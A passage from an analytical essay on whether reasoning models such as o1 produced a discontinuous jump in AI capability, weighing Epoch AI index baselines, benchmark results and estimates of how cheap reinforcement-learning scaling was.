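| Earlier pace, in points a year | Models used for the baseline | Jump at o1-preview | Total lead at o1 |
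|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 months | 45 months |
| 6.4 | Leading models without reasoning training, 2023 to early 2025 | 8 months | 18 months |
| 8.3 | Leading models from late 2021 to April 2024 | 6 months | 12 months |

The last column measures how far o1 was ahead of the old trend in December, and so includes the earlier jump.

The first baseline probably exaggerates the jump. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its competitors when it came out, so a trend that starts there looks flat. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4's score also runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which would put the pace before o1-preview anywhere from zero to about seven points a year. The longest baseline includes the rapid rise that led to GPT-4, but it depends on older models that were run on few of the same tests. The middle baseline includes models released after o1-preview, which may have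 benefited from the new methods. A jump of between six months and a year seems the most reasonable estimate.

Even this assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

On every baseline, the jump is far below the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial. But that threshold is hard to reach on a measure that changes so quickly, since at 3.0 points a year a ten-year jump would have had to exceed 30 points. By June 2026, the leading model on the index, Claude Fable 5, was about nine years ahead of that slow trend without any single step of that size, so the lasting increase in pace mattered more than the initial jump.

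It is also uncertain whether the index jumped or only started to rise faster. Epoch AI first fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and found that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. But two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, and if one occurred in September, the best fit would tend to put the bend too early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed separate lines for models with and without reasoning. On three of four measures, this approach predicted best and showed a single jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well.

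### Tests that moved more, and less

Scores on some individual tests rose much more than the index. On AIME, single-answer scores went from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 44.6 for o1-preview and 74.4 for o1. In programming contests, GPT-4o was rated higher than 11 per cent of human competitors and o1 higher than 89 per cent. Someone who followed only these tests would have concluded that AI had made a huge leap within months.

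METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, rose only from about 19 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 22 minutes with o1-preview. The horizon had doubled every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so o1-preview was slightly below the trend. The full o1, three months later, raised the horizon by about three-quarters.

The gains were also small on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported modest scores for o1 and asked why they differed so much from the model's results in mathematics. In Epoch AI's larger collection of tests, about a tenth showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, including one on creative writing and another on guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit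 working code and cannot use outside tools.

This pattern fits the training method, which works best where a computer can check the answer. It also fits METR's warning that the index may exaggerate progress.

The large jumps look smaller after adjusting for computation. Ord calculates that using a hundred times more computation per answer typically raises a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent on a test like AIME. Part of o1's leap therefore came from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor and attributed the gain about equally to better training and to longer reasoning, which made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer.

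Epoch AI also estimated that on several mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the computation. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20 per cent to the computation used. If the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. The tenfold estimate is very uncertain, and the tests behind it, like AIME, are ones on which reasoning helps most.

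### Ten times more, every few months

The first reasoning models used only a little of the available slack. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on the kind of reinforcement learning used to train them, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to increase it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

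OpenAI's next model, o3, came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much computation for training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concluded that this tenfold increase was almost certainly in reinforcement learning. It expected such rapid growth to end within about a year, when reinforcement learning would take up much of a developer's total training budget. After that, it could grow only as fast as the budget, or about fourfold a year.

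Ord explains why the early increases were good value. He estimates that using ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning improves results about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long. Each tenfold increase brings a similar benefit, but the early ones add less to the total cost of training than the later ones.

| Reinforcement learning, compared with initial training | Total training cost, with initial training as 1 | Increase from the previous row |
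|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

A developer could take the first of these tenfold steps almost for free, while the last would need a budget more than five times as large. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for initial training. Epoch AI thought the true figure was between 10 and 100 per cent. In October, Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected at most one more cheap tenfold step.

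Developers could have taken several of these steps at once if they had known what would happen. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field had no reliable way to predict the results of scaling up reinforcement learning, although scaling laws for initial training had existed for years. Developing a way to predict them took the team more than 400,000 processor-hours. Developers also needed enough suitable problems to train on. They learned something from each smaller step about the next, and in the meantime they had a better model to sell.

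### What 2026 showed

*METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post written after METR updated its measurements in 2026, also predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

Epoch's index shows no such slowdown through mid-2026. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, to GPT-5 in August 2025. It rose 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra stayed close to that pace in September.

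This doesn't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning, because developers had other ways to keep improving their models. They could pay for longer reasoning, find better training problems, increase the total training budget or use AI to speed up their research, as METR found at Anthropic. Companies publish too little about their training to show how much each contributed.

Ord's forecast was about how long the cheap gains would last, and the index doesn't measure cost. Progress can stay on the same trend line while developers move from using nearly free slack to paying full price for improvements. The cheap gains were probably almost gone within about a year of o1-preview, which matters for the efficient-market argument.

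### Two readings of the same record

A gradualist can point out that OpenAI sold an early version of o1 before the full model was ready, much as Christiano would expect. Simpler techniques had already produced some of the gain, competitors followed within months, and each increase in reinforcement learning justified its cost. The best general measure shows a jump probably equal to less than a year of progress.

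Someone who expects sudden jumps can reply that the slack should never have existed. Guo and colleagues conclude that, before any reinforcement learning, models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning". Ord estimates that releasing the first part of that potential added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training. If GPT-4 already had some of that potential, the world's richest technology companies missed a cheap and very valuable improvement for more than a year, even though its ingredients were public.

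The gradualist's account is stronger for the period after September 2024, when firms knew the method worked. The period before then resembles the years after GPT-3, when most companies were slow to act on published evidence but then moved in limited steps. The delay is a problem for the premise that firms use visible slack quickly, unless the slack wasn't visible because firms lacked the recipe.

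The two sides would also disagree about why the steps stayed small. Competition gave each laboratory a reason to release what it had, but they also didn't know how far the method would scale and had to build the problems and software as they went. If developers find another cheap method when they can predict its results and already have the tools to use it, they could make in one step the progress that took most of a year after o1-preview.
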